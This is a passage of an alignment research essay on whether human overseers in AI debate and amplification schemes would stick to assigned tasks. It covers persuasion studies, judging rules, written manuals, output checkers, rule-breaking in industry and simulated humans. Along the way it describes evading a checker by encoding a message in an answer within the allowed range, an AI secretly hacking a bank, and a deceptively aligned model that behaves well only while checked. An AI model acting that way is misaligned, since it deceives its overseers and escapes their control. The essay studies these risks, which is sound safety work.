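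Collman also argued that questions would go unanswered even if the judge only ever came to believe true statements. This is right for the fire example. For everyday questions, the commenter's objection mostly holds, and how often judges would depart from the assigned task depends a good deal on how easy they are to persuade.

### How persuadable are people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat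 did. The AI systems moved people another 4.6 points.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

Accuracy did not seem to matter much. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate. These are correlations, but they are a concern for a method that relies on a judge noticing which side is right.

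In another experiment, the persuader asked people to give some or all of their £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by about 21p. This is closer to the judge's situation because the AI got people to do something at a small cost to themselves.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop may reassure people worried about elections, but it is less reassuring for debate, where the judge votes right after reading.

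The study does not test the question-ignoring argument. Each person heard from one persuader, whereas debate relies on an opponent who can point out what is false. The participants had no judging rules either. They could change their minds or give away the £1 without disobeying anyone, so the results can't show how many would give a verdict they knew the rules forbade. They were also online survey participants, and designers could select and train their judges. (Other researchers have run debates with human judges, but mostly to measure accuracy.)

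One result bears on the idea of showing the judge only small pieces. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds, as the human debaters had needed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Length and speed changed together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Short statements probably protect a judge to some extent, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

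### What later researchers ask of the judge

Formal work on debate mostly assumes that the judge will obey. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge "not as a player in the debate game" but as a setting that fixes the permitted answers, the rules of argument and the payoffs. Collman's judge, however, is a player, because she has a stake in what the debaters learn and votes accordingly. Leaving out such a judge is a gap in Kovařík and Carey's model rather than a mistake, since they say that they don't analyse the judge's role in detail.

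Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, asked which instructions would work. He wanted a rule that rewards honesty once the debaters are skilled, gives them useful feedback before then, and could plausibly be followed by a person with some coaching. His test case is a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and must decide the total of a long list. The debaters are supposed to keep halving the list, as in the prime-counting example, until the judge can see that one of them is wrong.

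Demski thinks the scheme fails if the judge votes for whichever side she believes. Early in training, both debaters' claims are unreliable, so she has no reason to reward the one who splits the list properly. Later, she expects the debater who answers first to have taken the true answer, so she believes that debater whether or not it gives any support.

Paul Christiano answered that the judge's verdict should depend on how much time is left in the debate. If none is left, she makes her best guess. If there is time left and nobody has challenged a statement, she assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a slightly shorter debate. Under the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, debaters who disagreed about X and then about a smaller point Y would debate Y, and the judge would decide on Y alone. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought that the judge should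 just state her honest opinion and that trainers could make up for weak early feedback with other data.

Christiano's rules need a more obedient judge than Kosoy's. She has to act on an assumption she may not share and set aside the question the debate began with. But she is left with a small question and little reason to care about anything else. Demski had asked whether people would follow the rule, but most of the discussion was about whether the rule would reward honesty if they did.

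A later proposal, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, has the judge score each turn. A debater gains a point for an apparently decisive objection to the previous argument, and the opponent loses two. This would work well for "What is 2 + 2?", because a plan to prevent extinction is no objection to "4". It would help less with the post's example, "What should I do with this $100 bill I found?", because a better use for the money would be a good objection.

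*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed account of what a judge has to do. It sets out what would have to be true for debate to keep an AI agent honest while it does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is meant to show that the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, and that its surroundings can tolerate that many errors.

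One of their main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. They expect random errors to average out over training but worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by debaters exploiting the judge's biases or emotions. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn about evaluators' biases.

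So in assuming that the judge rewards correct answers, they also assume that she follows instructions. A judge who knowingly rewards a wrong answer because it will do more good would count as a source of systematic error. But the errors they describe are unintentional, and so are the errors their proposed evidence would detect. They suggest trial debates in areas such as mathematics, where testers can compare the verdicts with known answers. Such a trial would expose a judge who can't follow a proof, but it would miss one who departs from her instructions only when offered something she thinks is worth it, unless a debater in the trial made her such an offer.

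Their design is still fairly well protected, partly for other reasons. People judge only the small disputes at the ends of a debate's branches. The debates are about questions such as whether an answer is true, and one suggested check on a finished paper is whether it is informative about the original question. A paper that ignores the question should fail that check. The design also leaves out questions that involve value judgements, but this helps less than it seems to, because a factual question can have consequences that the judge cares about. For example, a judge who is asked whether a new training method works might be tempted to say it doesn't if a debater has convinced her that it will help somebody build a dangerous system.

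Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Three of them, with another colleague, were more pessimistic in a later paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues). They argue that alignment research is full of tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving (2025) tries to design a debate that works even when the judge makes mistakes. He models the judge as a function that takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness. He assumes she is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. On up to a fraction ε of questions, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.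 If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up no matter which questions the judge gets wrong.

This is useful against departures from the task because it doesn't matter why the judge is wrong. A wrong verdict counts against the same allowance whether she gave it to save the world or because she was tired.

As Irving says, the difficulty is choosing μ. The judge may do well on the questions people normally ask and badly on the ones that trained debaters bring to her. If she would depart on one ordinary question in 1,000 and ε is 1%, she passes easily. But debaters who win by tempting her will look for questions like that one, and if such questions make up half of those she judges, she departs half the time. We should expect pressure in this direction if the question-ignoring argument is right.

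A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, which gives some idea of how often the ordinary judge is wrong. This should work for mistakes but is less likely to work for departures, since a team of experts may see the same reasons to break the rules and find them even more convincing.

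## Can written procedures hold a person to the task?

In debate, the most promising fixes limited what the judge could read and what she could reward. The designers of an amplification system could similarly limit H by writing down how she should handle each kind of question and telling her to stick to it. William Saunders, an alignment researcher, has described three ways to picture H, which differ in how much of the thinking the designers do before she sees a question.

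### From common sense to a manual

In the loosest version, H is a worker on an online job marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. She reads one question, thinks briefly, and uses common sense to decide what to ask other workers and what to write back. If this is safe, it's because she means well and thinks the way people do. The workers also write to each other in ordinary language, so somebody can read the messages.

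In the strictest version, H is a lookup table. A team of safety researchers writes 100 million questions that they believe cover all human reasoning, and beside each one, the subquestions to send out and simple code for combining the replies. Any safety has to come from the team, who can use what they know about AI safety, prove things about the table, and run demonstrations. At five minutes a row, writing the table would take more than 4,000 years of full-time work.

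The overseer's manual is a compromise that relies on a worker only because a full table of answers would be too long. A team writes a guide to splitting up and answering questions, and the worker studies it and applies it while the team monitors her. The team has already watched many people like her use the manual, so they know roughly what she will write. Saunders compares this to translation. Nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can train a translator to translate any of those sentences on demand.

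Suppose the marketplace worker in the transit example gets the question "What will the first design cost to build?" from the tree. She estimates the cost from comparable projects, as before. She decides for herself whether buying land counts as building, and the worker with the other design may decide differently. If she thinks the city should spend the money on its water supply, little besides her conscience stops her from writing that instead of a figure, or from raising the figure slightly.

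The lookup table has a row for the question, and that row sends out "Which completed projects most resemble the first design?" and "What did each cost per kilometre?" The code then multiplies the median cost per kilometre by the length of the line. No person is involved at this step who could act on an opinion about water. But if the parent typed "desgin", the table may have no matching row, and the system would fail on a typo that any worker would have corrected without thinking.

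Suppose the worker's manual has a chapter on cost estimates that tells her to use at least five completed projects, take final costs instead of original budgets, include land, and not comment on whether the city should build the project. She still has to choose which projects are comparable, and she can tell that "desgin" means "design". But she and anyone who checks her work also know that writing about water would break the rules.

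A written manual helps because the designers can check a worker's method even where they have no standard for grading her answers. A worker whose whole job is to be helpful can sincerely believe that adding a paragraph about water is part of it, but with a manual she knows she is breaking a rule. This should deter people who take promises seriously, though not a strict consequentialist.

Saunders worried that a sensible, well-meaning worker might hand control to an unsafe program, deliberately or by accident, and he thought only careful design beforehand could prevent this. His *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) shows how easily such a person might go wrong. The worker, H, has to work out what the user wants done, so she asks two harmless-looking questions, "What are the user's values?" and then "What action is best according to these values?" The first answer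 will be a rough model of those values, so with the second question she is asking for whatever action scores highest on that model, even if it does so only because the model is wrong.

In the comments on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano suggested as a fix that H ask, "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" (A corrigible system is disposed to help its overseers and accept their correction.) Remembering that she is guessing gives H a reason to check with the user. If she looked for the best action under a fixed list of values, she would have no such reason and might come to see the user's objections as an obstacle. For the same reason, H shouldn't ask for the fastest way to make the user toast unless she weighs the pros and cons of each method as she searches.

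H could have good character and still not know to avoid the toast question, which is a strong argument for having a manual. But the example also suggests that a manual would be hard to write. Dai and Saunders both knew Christiano's work well, yet they had misread his original explanation of the example, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too. Christiano conceded that the explanation was confusing, and said he couldn't write the instruction well because he didn't know exactly what H should do to be corrigible.

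### Short messages

Designers can also limit how much each Node reads and writes. Saunders calls a person with no such limit a high-bandwidth overseer. She has between 15 minutes and a day, and looks at as much of the material as she can. Every message a low-bandwidth overseer reads, whether the question or a reply from another Node, comes from a fixed, finite set. She can pass on material she hasn't looked at.

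Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 possible messages would probably be safe and that a set of 10^30 probably wouldn't. Those sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of typical English, by Saunders's conversion.

The main purpose of limiting messages is to keep out any that would turn H against the system, such as a clever argument or a blackmail threat, and to stop one Node passing them to the next. A short message has less room for an argument, and people can test a small set of messages. Christiano estimated that ten people who each tried a new question every 30 seconds would get through about 2 million a year. At that rate, 500 people could try 100 million. Nobody will ever try 10^30 messages, because even at a billion a second it would take about 30 trillion years.

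If designers can test H on every message, they can also record her responses in a lookup table. So, as Saunders points out, anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do some task should also doubt that many copies of a low-bandwidth H could do it.

The limits also make departures harder, lowering both p and V in the toy model. They put every Node, including the top one, in roughly the position of the Node working out construction costs, who knew too little to be confident that something else mattered more. With only ten words for a reply, a Node also can't do much about whatever else might matter.

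Some departures fit in very short messages, though. In the France example, the answer "42" is shorter than "Paris". A limit on messages also can't remove what H already knew when she sat down, and she didn't learn about "42" from the question. The limits block good departures too. In the deportation timetable example, a low-bandwidth H would see only a fragment about platform capacity and answer it well, without knowing what it was for.

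They also make the system lose some of H's abilities. A translator relies on knowledge that she can't fully put into words, and she needs to see the whole sentence to use it. If no Node sees all of it, that knowledge is lost. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse, and that after enough splitting H might be left recommending a dictionary. He hoped that the system could learn to make safe use of outside help, such as human translators.

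Christiano was more hopeful about images. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what is in a picture. One debater might say it's a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend that by saying that two lines at the edge of the left ear meet at 60 degrees. The claims get more specific until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at it. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. A commenter replied that we can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike without being able to say how, so there is no argument to break into pieces.

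Saunders concludes that with a low-bandwidth system, humans first work out how to reason explicitly and the system then learns what they worked out, so people shouldn't describe the system as learning to reason from humans.

Dai thinks the same loss affects H's understanding of the task. To be helpful, a person forms a picture of the user, uses it to work out what the request means, and balances the request against the user's morals and the need to keep the user in control. Much of this is as hard to put into words as translation. Dai expects that if H learns it only in small pieces, H will be overly literal and misread ambiguous requests without noticing. Learning it from outside experts has the same problem, because long exchanges could corrupt the experts and short ones would leave out most of what they know.

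He gives the example of an AI that is asked to make some money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know its user would think this wrong. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence. He would call the AI incorrigible only if it had kept the hack secret to avoid being corrected. In the terms used earlier, an overly literal H shows inability rather than departure. So very short messages may reduce departures partly by leaving H too ignorant to depart, while causing more misunderstandings. One commenter was unsure whether any intermediate message length would limit both problems well enough.

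### Who has to foresee the mistakes?

Dai also objected to the lookup table and the manual. Part of the appeal of Christiano's approach was that the system would learn to reason in ways people endorse, so researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning before building it. If the reasoning is written into the table or the manual, researchers have to find those problems after all.

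Saunders agreed "to some extent". A team with a lookup table needs a way to fix every mistake in it, which could take a lot of resources. A team with a manual can also rely on the worker to notice things such as typos, though she will notice less if she sees very little.

Saunders still thought this easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's attempt to work out the mathematics of a reliable agent in advance. That approach aims for a compact theory, in which a mistake can ruin everything, while a table with 100 million rows has room for safeguards. The team could add a misspelled version of every question, or 1,000 different checks for answers that look wrong. They would still need a process that could correct any way the reasoning might fail, which he expected to be tricky.

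This is a fair reply about mistakes, but it raises a problem with departures from the task. The manual is more robust than the table because the worker can depart from the literal question when she sees that it is wrong. She acts on what her parent meant when she reads "desgin" as "design", and on what her parent needs when she includes land because a figure without it would mislead the council. Adding a paragraph about the water supply would go further in the same direction. The team has to tell her where to stop, but no wording will settle every case.

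One rule that might work is to correct the question only when the parent would obviously agree that the correction is what she meant, and otherwise to send it back. That deals with "desgin" and with the water supply. It leaves the question about land to H's judgement, but a wrong guess there does little harm.

Udell offered another answer to Dai's objection in a 2022 paper on HCH, which proposed giving H a rulebook during training. For example, she must never search through all possible programs for one that produces an answer, and must reply "unable to safely answer this question" when the subject is political. The designers can forbid whole areas where dangers seem likely, so they don't have to foresee each danger. Udell accepts that this will make the system less useful.

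Keeping strictly to Udell's rule might make the system a lot less useful. Choosing between two transit designs is a political question, and so is deciding how much disruption to the city centre a given saving is worth. An H who followed the rule could report what the tunnels cost and then refuse to say which design to build. A commenter asked whether people would have to give up on such a system's help with moral and social progress. Udell thought so, at least until an early system had helped researchers build a better one.

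### Cases the rulebook doesn't cover

Udell expected a model trained on someone who keeps to the rulebook to infer that it should do so in other cases too. A gap in this reasoning came up in the same comment thread. After training, the model may face stronger reasons to break the rules than any in its training data, so it would have no example of what to do. Some models would keep following the rulebook in that situation and others wouldn't.

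This could easily happen. Suppose a really compelling reason to break the rules turns up in one question in a million, and H answers 100,000 questions during training. There is then about a 90% chance that she never meets one. An H who would follow the manual whatever happened and an H who would follow it until lives were at stake would leave identical records. (What a model learns from someone who follows rules reluctantly is a further problem.)

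The designers could stage some emergencies during training, but H would have to believe in them. If she suspects a drill, she loses nothing by following the manual, and the record shows only how she behaves in drills. It is also unclear which behaviour the designers should want, since, as the commenter pointed out, a person should clearly overrule any fixed manual in some cases. Udell agreed that the model would struggle to draw the right conclusion from such data, and had come to think that the whole approach depends on powerful tools for inspecting what a model has learned.

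Designers could also check each output and reject any that strays from the task. Where a program can do this reliably, checking sounds like a complete solution. If the system asks for a cost and H writes about water, the program sends her reply back.

The objection is that H's motives stay the same. In the France example, if the checker won't let her write "42", she'll look for another way to convey it that the checker allows.

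Ordinary answers leave a person a lot of room to follow her own judgement. Suppose an honest estimate of the construction cost could be anything from £2.7 billion to £3.3 billion, and H reports it to the nearest million. She has 601 acceptable answers, enough to signal one word from a list of 600 to a reader who knows the list. But usually she doesn't need a code. If she wants the council to give up on tunnels and fix the water supply, she can report £3.3 billion, which is on the subject, in the right format and within the range that competent estimators might give.

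Making H round her answer to the nearest £100 million would help, because she would have only seven answers to choose from, though she could still choose the highest. Asking several copies of H and taking the middle answer wouldn't help much, because they all have the same reason to exaggerate.

The check is still worth having because it makes most departures from the task less effective, so doing the task is more often the best thing H can do. If she can't get a message about water past the checker, she may as well answer the question about transit. The commenter worried that this works like locking H in a box, which gets less reassuring as the system gets more capable. He also worried that H may have no reason to leave the task through years of ordinary questions and then have a very good one, for example when someone asks for the last piece of information needed to build a far more powerful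 AI. The designers would then be relying on a check that nobody had seriously tried to get round.

### What workers do with rulebooks

People in dangerous industries have worked under long manuals for decades, and researchers have studied how they use them. The psychologist James Reason, who spent much of his career studying industrial accidents, sorts deliberate rule-breaking into four classes in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008).

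- Routine violations save effort. Reason's comparison is with the muddy track that people wear across a park because the official path goes the long way round.
- Optimising violations serve some personal aim, such as excitement. A bored ship's officer might sail too close to another vessel to show off.
- Situational violations happen when people can't get the job done within the rules.
- Exceptional violations happen in unusual circumstances. Two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into the inspection pit and collapses from poisonous gas. His colleague has had training for exactly this and knows he should stay out and radio for help. He jumps in after him and collapses too.

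Routine violations are the slackness described earlier. The colleague at the pit is closer to H, because he breaks a good rule out of concern for somebody else. But he acts on impulse, whereas H has thought about it and still wants to jump.

Manuals can cause situational violations by banning actions that a job requires. After each accident, managers tend to ban whatever the workers did just before it, so the list of permitted actions shrinks while the actions needed to finish the job stay the same. British Rail, which amended its rule book every six months, banned shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. Sometimes, however, the coupling was too short to reach except at the moment when the wagons met and squashed the buffers, so a shunter had to be between the wagons to connect them. In the last years before 1994, shunters died this way every year.

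A team that added a rule each time they caught H departing from the task could end up in the same position. Suppose a rule requires H to base her estimate on five comparable projects, but only three exist. She has to break the rule or return no estimate. Reason observes that people who first break a rule out of necessity often find the new way easier, and it becomes a habit.

Breaking the rules can also be the right thing to do. In 1988, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, the emergency procedure was to gather near the galley, towards the top of the accommodation block. More than an hour later a fireball hit that area, and most of the people who had followed the procedure died. The survivors included divers who had ignored it, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. Two years earlier, operators at Chernobyl had shut down one safety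 system after another to finish a test. Both groups had decided that the procedure didn't suit their situation, but Reason calls the divers' action a correct violation and the operators' a mistaken one.

One of his other categories is malicious compliance, which is a problem for the stick-to-the-task check. British train crews in a dispute would sometimes work to rule, taking every break they were entitled to until trains were scattered across the country at the end of the day. An H who disapproved of a task could likewise follow every line of the manual, answer each question exactly as worded, and make sure the result was useless.

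Supervision and punishment seem to explain fairly little of why people break rules. Reason describes a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform in which they accounted for 20% of the variation in rule-breaking. A model with four other factors accounted for 64%, and adding supervision and punishment raised this only to 67%. The comparison is a little unfair, since one of the four factors was whether people expected to break the rules. The others were how well managers had planned the work, whether people saw a better way of doing it, and how skilled and powerful they felt. Someone at the top of a very large hierarchy of assistants would probably see better ways of doing the work and feel quite powerful.

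Workers also don't always follow written procedures. Reason cites a survey of a British petrochemical plant in which people reported using procedures for 80% of safety-critical and quality-critical jobs, but for only 30% of problem-solving and 10% of maintenance. More than half of both operators and managers used unofficial notes, known as "black books". One reason people gave for not following the official procedures was that the job wouldn't get done if they did.

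Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, asked similar questions at a large chemical company. They interviewed 26 workers who used procedures every day and 13 administrators who helped manage the procedures. On average, the workers said they deviated 30.8% of the time, while the administrators guessed 19.8%. Answers in both groups ranged from 0% to 90%, so with this few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

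Twelve of the workers described deviating from procedures on purpose and none described doing it by accident, whereas five of the administrators mentioned accidents. Many workers thought they knew a better way. One, who loaded rail cars, did all the jobs at ground level before climbing up, instead of following the order in the procedure. Seven workers also mentioned the influence of their coworkers, which no administrator did.

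Three administrators based their guesses on internal error reports, and those guesses averaged just 5%. Designers would probably make the same mistake if they used logged errors to estimate how often H departs. A departure that works doesn't look like an error, and H has no reason to report it.

Some of this carries over directly. A bad manual will lead to violations even if H is conscientious, so the team should watch people use it and let them help rewrite it. Unofficial habits are also likely to develop among real workers who answer thousands of questions and talk to each other. They are less of a problem in HCH itself, where each copy of H starts with no memory of earlier violations that had no consequences.

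But the man loading rail cars wanted them loaded, and most violations in these studies likewise come from people who share the procedure's aim but dislike its method. Reason's main remedy is to make the official method the quickest one that works. That would help an H who was tired of finding five comparable projects, but not one who thinks the city shouldn't be asking about transit, because a better way of estimating tunnel costs doesn't make tunnels matter more to her.

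High stakes may also affect H differently. Five of the workers whom Mendoza and colleagues interviewed said they deviated less when a job was dangerous, whereas H is most likely to depart from the procedure when the stakes are high. In a chemical plant, the danger comes from doing the job wrong, and the procedure protects people from it. H departs when she thinks following the procedure will cause harm, so the divers on Piper Alpha are a better guide to her behaviour than someone handling chemicals with extra care.

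Designers could at least avoid putting H in the shunters' position by making sure she can always do something useful within the rules. Udell's "unable to safely answer" does this for questions that look dangerous. For the water supply, she could use the message suggested earlier and offer to answer a more important question instead. Somebody would have to read these replies and sometimes act on them, because a worker who has sent 200 without a response will soon start putting her suggestions in the answer box.

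## Does it matter whether the person is simulated or approximated?

The worker whose suggestions nobody reads is a real person with a salary, colleagues, and a supervisor who can ask her what's wrong. The finished system replaces her with perfect copies in the ideal version, and in any version that could be built, with a model trained on her answers or on the marks she gives. The replacement may keep her reasons for leaving the task even if it loses her reasons for sticking to it.

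### Three definitions

Ideal HCH answers a question exactly as H would if she could consult HCH. *Humans Consulting HCH* also defines versions that someone could build, which replace the perfect copies of H with a learning algorithm.

HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm, P. Its answer is P's prediction of what H would say after consulting HCHᴾ. That sounds circular, but it can be built up one level at a time:

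- At level 0, the answer is P's prediction of what H would say with no help.
- At level n, the answer is P's prediction of what H would say if she could consult level n − 1.

In the transit example, P first learns to predict H's unaided answers to small questions, such as what a kilometre of tunnel usually costs. H then takes on a larger question, such as the total cost of the first design, with the level-0 predictions to help her, and P learns to predict what she writes. A few levels later, P is predicting how she would choose between the designs. HCHᴾ is the limit of this process. Nobody can reach it, because every level needs its own round of training, so a real project would stop somewhere. (The circular definition alone can also have several different solutions.)

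HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH, which is P's single, direct guess at what the unlimited tree of perfect copies would answer. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to implement. The two also differ when the person departs from the assigned task. If the ideal tree would find a reason to write "42" after the equivalent of centuries of research, a good enough prediction of the tree is "42". HCHᴾ returns "42" only if P predicts that H would write it with the much weaker help available at that level.

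In max-HCHᴬ, H scores answers instead of writing them, and she can consult max-HCHᴬ as she does so. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, A, searches for the output that she scores highest. An earlier version of *Humans Consulting HCH* contrasts this with maximising the score that ideal HCH would give. Christiano thought maximising HCH's score was much more likely to lead to good actions, but nobody can supply those scores, so conventional training can't use them.

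HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and max-HCHᴬ can't be more capable than A. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably be as capable as A, but HCHᴾ probably couldn't be as capable as P. He also thought that the more guarded H is, the less the system can do, but the more likely the system is to reflect her interests.

### A perfect copy with nothing to lose

An exact simulation of H has all her motives, so it has every reason she has to depart from the task. If she would write "42" at her desk, the simulation would write it too.

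H's surroundings aren't copied with her. At work, she knows that her supervisor might read what she writes, that she could lose her job, and that her colleagues would have to deal with an angry council. If she drifts from the task, somebody can explain why it matters. None of this can affect a copy that exists for one question. The designers can coach the copy only by coaching the real H and copying her again.

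A copy who thinks she is at work on an ordinary day still expects to be paid and behaves accordingly. But it would be hard to keep her believing it is an ordinary day. Nobody can build HCH in the real world, so a Node who sends out a question and gets back a huge amount of research a moment later has good evidence that she isn't in an office.

In the toy model, H departs once her confidence, p, exceeds (1 + c) / V, where c is the downside of breaking the rule and V is the value of her alternative. Suppose c is again 500, with 400 coming from her job and her colleagues' good opinion and 100 from her conscience and the harm to the designers' trust. If V is 1,000, the real H departs when p exceeds 0.501. For a copy who knows she is a copy, only the 100 still applies, because she has no job or colleagues to lose but can still damage the designers' trust. She therefore departs when p exceeds 0.101.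 V stays the same because a real council still reads the answer.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why designers who plan to simulate someone should consider why she follows instructions as well as how often. Someone who keeps to the task because she promised to would change very little, but someone who does so mainly for fear of being sacked would be a very poor choice, even if her record were spotless.

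Some departures would become rarer. Nobody can bribe a copy of H or offer her a better job, and she can't pick up bad habits from coworkers. If the designers copy H at nine o'clock on a good morning, every run of the copy starts from that state.

Yudkowsky (2015), an alignment researcher, pointed out a related weakness in systems that predict their operator's answers instead of asking for them. He was replying to the claim that such a system fails badly only if it predicts wrongly or if asking the real person would also have failed. He thought this was true only if the person would behave the same way without having seen the earlier questions. After answering 99 questions about tunnels, H might have noticed that somebody is planning something awful, or just have learned how the council uses her figures. If the system predicted those 99 answers instead, she would get the hundredth question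 without knowing any of this.

### Asking a simulated person what is good

Two proposals use a simulated person for much more than a cost estimate. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define a goal for a powerful AI without writing down anybody's values. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that would work out the right values, rather than listing those values directly.

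Christiano's process starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain and a description of an ideal computer with unlimited memory and time. The person has the computer to herself, thinks for as long as she likes, and eventually returns a result, which defines how good each outcome is. The AI tries to achieve outcomes that are good by that definition. It can reason about how the process would turn out without running it. For example, it might work out that the person would object to torture long before it could predict anything else she would say. Christiano claimed this was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously end terribly, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

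The person is supposed to work out what should be done and report it. Christiano can expect her to comply because she cares about the world and the assignment is to say what would be best for it, so she has no narrow question to abandon. This resembles the city that asks HCH which question to ask, and it avoids the France problem in the same way. It also means that nobody could use the system for a narrow request, such as getting a railway timetable.

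The person could still fail to do what the designers hoped. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter compared her to someone kidnapped and shut in a box until she answers a moral question, and said that after ten years she might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably first make herself a very pleasant place to live, with a community to work alongside. Another objection was that she might enjoy living there so much that she never answers the question.

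A more worrying possibility is that she stops acting in our interests. If self-interest turns out to be a large part of what people value, the simulated people might tell the AI to look after them instead of the biological people outside. Unlike a real H, a simulated H doesn't share a world with the people who ask her questions. Christiano said that one of the first things she would realise is that her situation is hypothetical, and that this would change his own view of how much people in hypotheticals matter. Designers could try to consult only simulated people whose lives are indistinguishable from real ones, so that none of them realises this. But it is hard to ask somebody what an AI should do with the world without revealing that they are simulated.

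Even an "exact" simulation of a person involves some choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post criticising the proposal, asks whether the simulated person should get hungry. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But being able to suffer hunger is also part of why people care about others who are hungry. Whoever builds the simulation has to decide, and the decision could affect the resulting values.

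Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval proposal, or QACI, needs only one real day of the person's time:

1. A computer creates a large file of random data, about a gigabyte in one version, and shows it to the user.
2. She thinks for a day and sends back a file of her own.
3. Only then does the AI start running. Its goal depends on what she would have sent back if the first file had contained a different message, such as "What should the utility function be?"

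A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. Few people could write one for the whole world in a day, so she can return a formula that refers to another imagined day, on which she opens a file containing her notes so far. This can repeat indefinitely, with a fresh copy of her each day. Leake and Persson give the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

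In QACI, the person is supposed to read her notes, make some progress, and leave good notes for the next copy. Leake expects her to comply because she knows and supports the plan, and because it works only if she does her part. The AI starts running after she has replied, so it has little chance to influence her.

The real user opens the file and finds noise, so anyone who finds a readable question will also know immediately that her day is an imagined one. QACI therefore can't rely on any motive that depends on her expecting a normal evening afterwards. That may be all right for someone who has worried about this problem for years, but it would be strange to ask it of a contractor.

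Leake also noted that on one of a million imagined days, the user might get hit by a truck on a walk, or spill coffee on the keyboard and submit nonsense. Leake suggested asking 1,000 copies slightly different versions of the question and filtering out the garbled replies. This should work for spilled coffee but much less well for a user who departs from the task, because all 1,000 copies would have roughly the same reasons to do so.

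### One record, three people

Designers who can't scan H's brain have to learn about her from her written answers, which they use to train a model to produce similar ones. Suppose H answered 100,000 questions during training, all as assigned. As with the manual, that record could have come from an H who does the task because it is her job, or from an H who would make an exception for very high stakes. It could also have come from a third H, who would much rather tell the council about its water supply and does the task only because she would otherwise lose her place on the project, along with any chance to do some good later.

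Their answers match all through training but come apart on new questions:

| New situation | H who does the task | H who makes exceptions | H who complies to stay on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cost question, and a supervisor will check | Gives the figure | Gives the figure | Gives the figure |
| A cost question where an honest figure would get people killed, and a supervisor will check | Gives the figure | Departs | Departs only if it is worth losing her place |
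| An ordinary cost question, and nobody will ever check | Gives the figure | Gives the figure | Writes about the water supply |

More questions of the ordinary kind wouldn't help tell the three people apart. By Bayes' rule, evidence favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation, and all three people were certain to produce this record. The model's behaviour in new situations then depends on what the learning algorithm already favours, including what the model learned about people from the text it was trained on before it saw H.

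The H who complies to stay on the project is deceptively aligned in the sense used here, because she wants something else and complies for strategic reasons. That is a harsh term for someone who hasn't lied to anyone, and many good employees would fit it some of the time. Part of H might also fit it when the rest doesn't, for example if one member of a team is complying only until he can act on his own aims.

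Learning from such an H seems unsafe, even if she is only partly like this. A model could pick up her habit of behaving well until nobody is checking without picking up her concern for people with bad water, since a record about bus routes contains almost nothing about what she would do if she were free. It might have different aims instead. Tests would reveal little, because such a model would do well on any test it could recognise. Even if the model did share her aims, it would be waiting for a chance to do something its designers hadn't asked for.

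With actual people, the three records would probably differ. If they were identical, nothing would push the learning algorithm towards the more complicated explanation, because "she does what people ask" is simpler than "she does what people ask while hoping for something better" and fits the record just as well.

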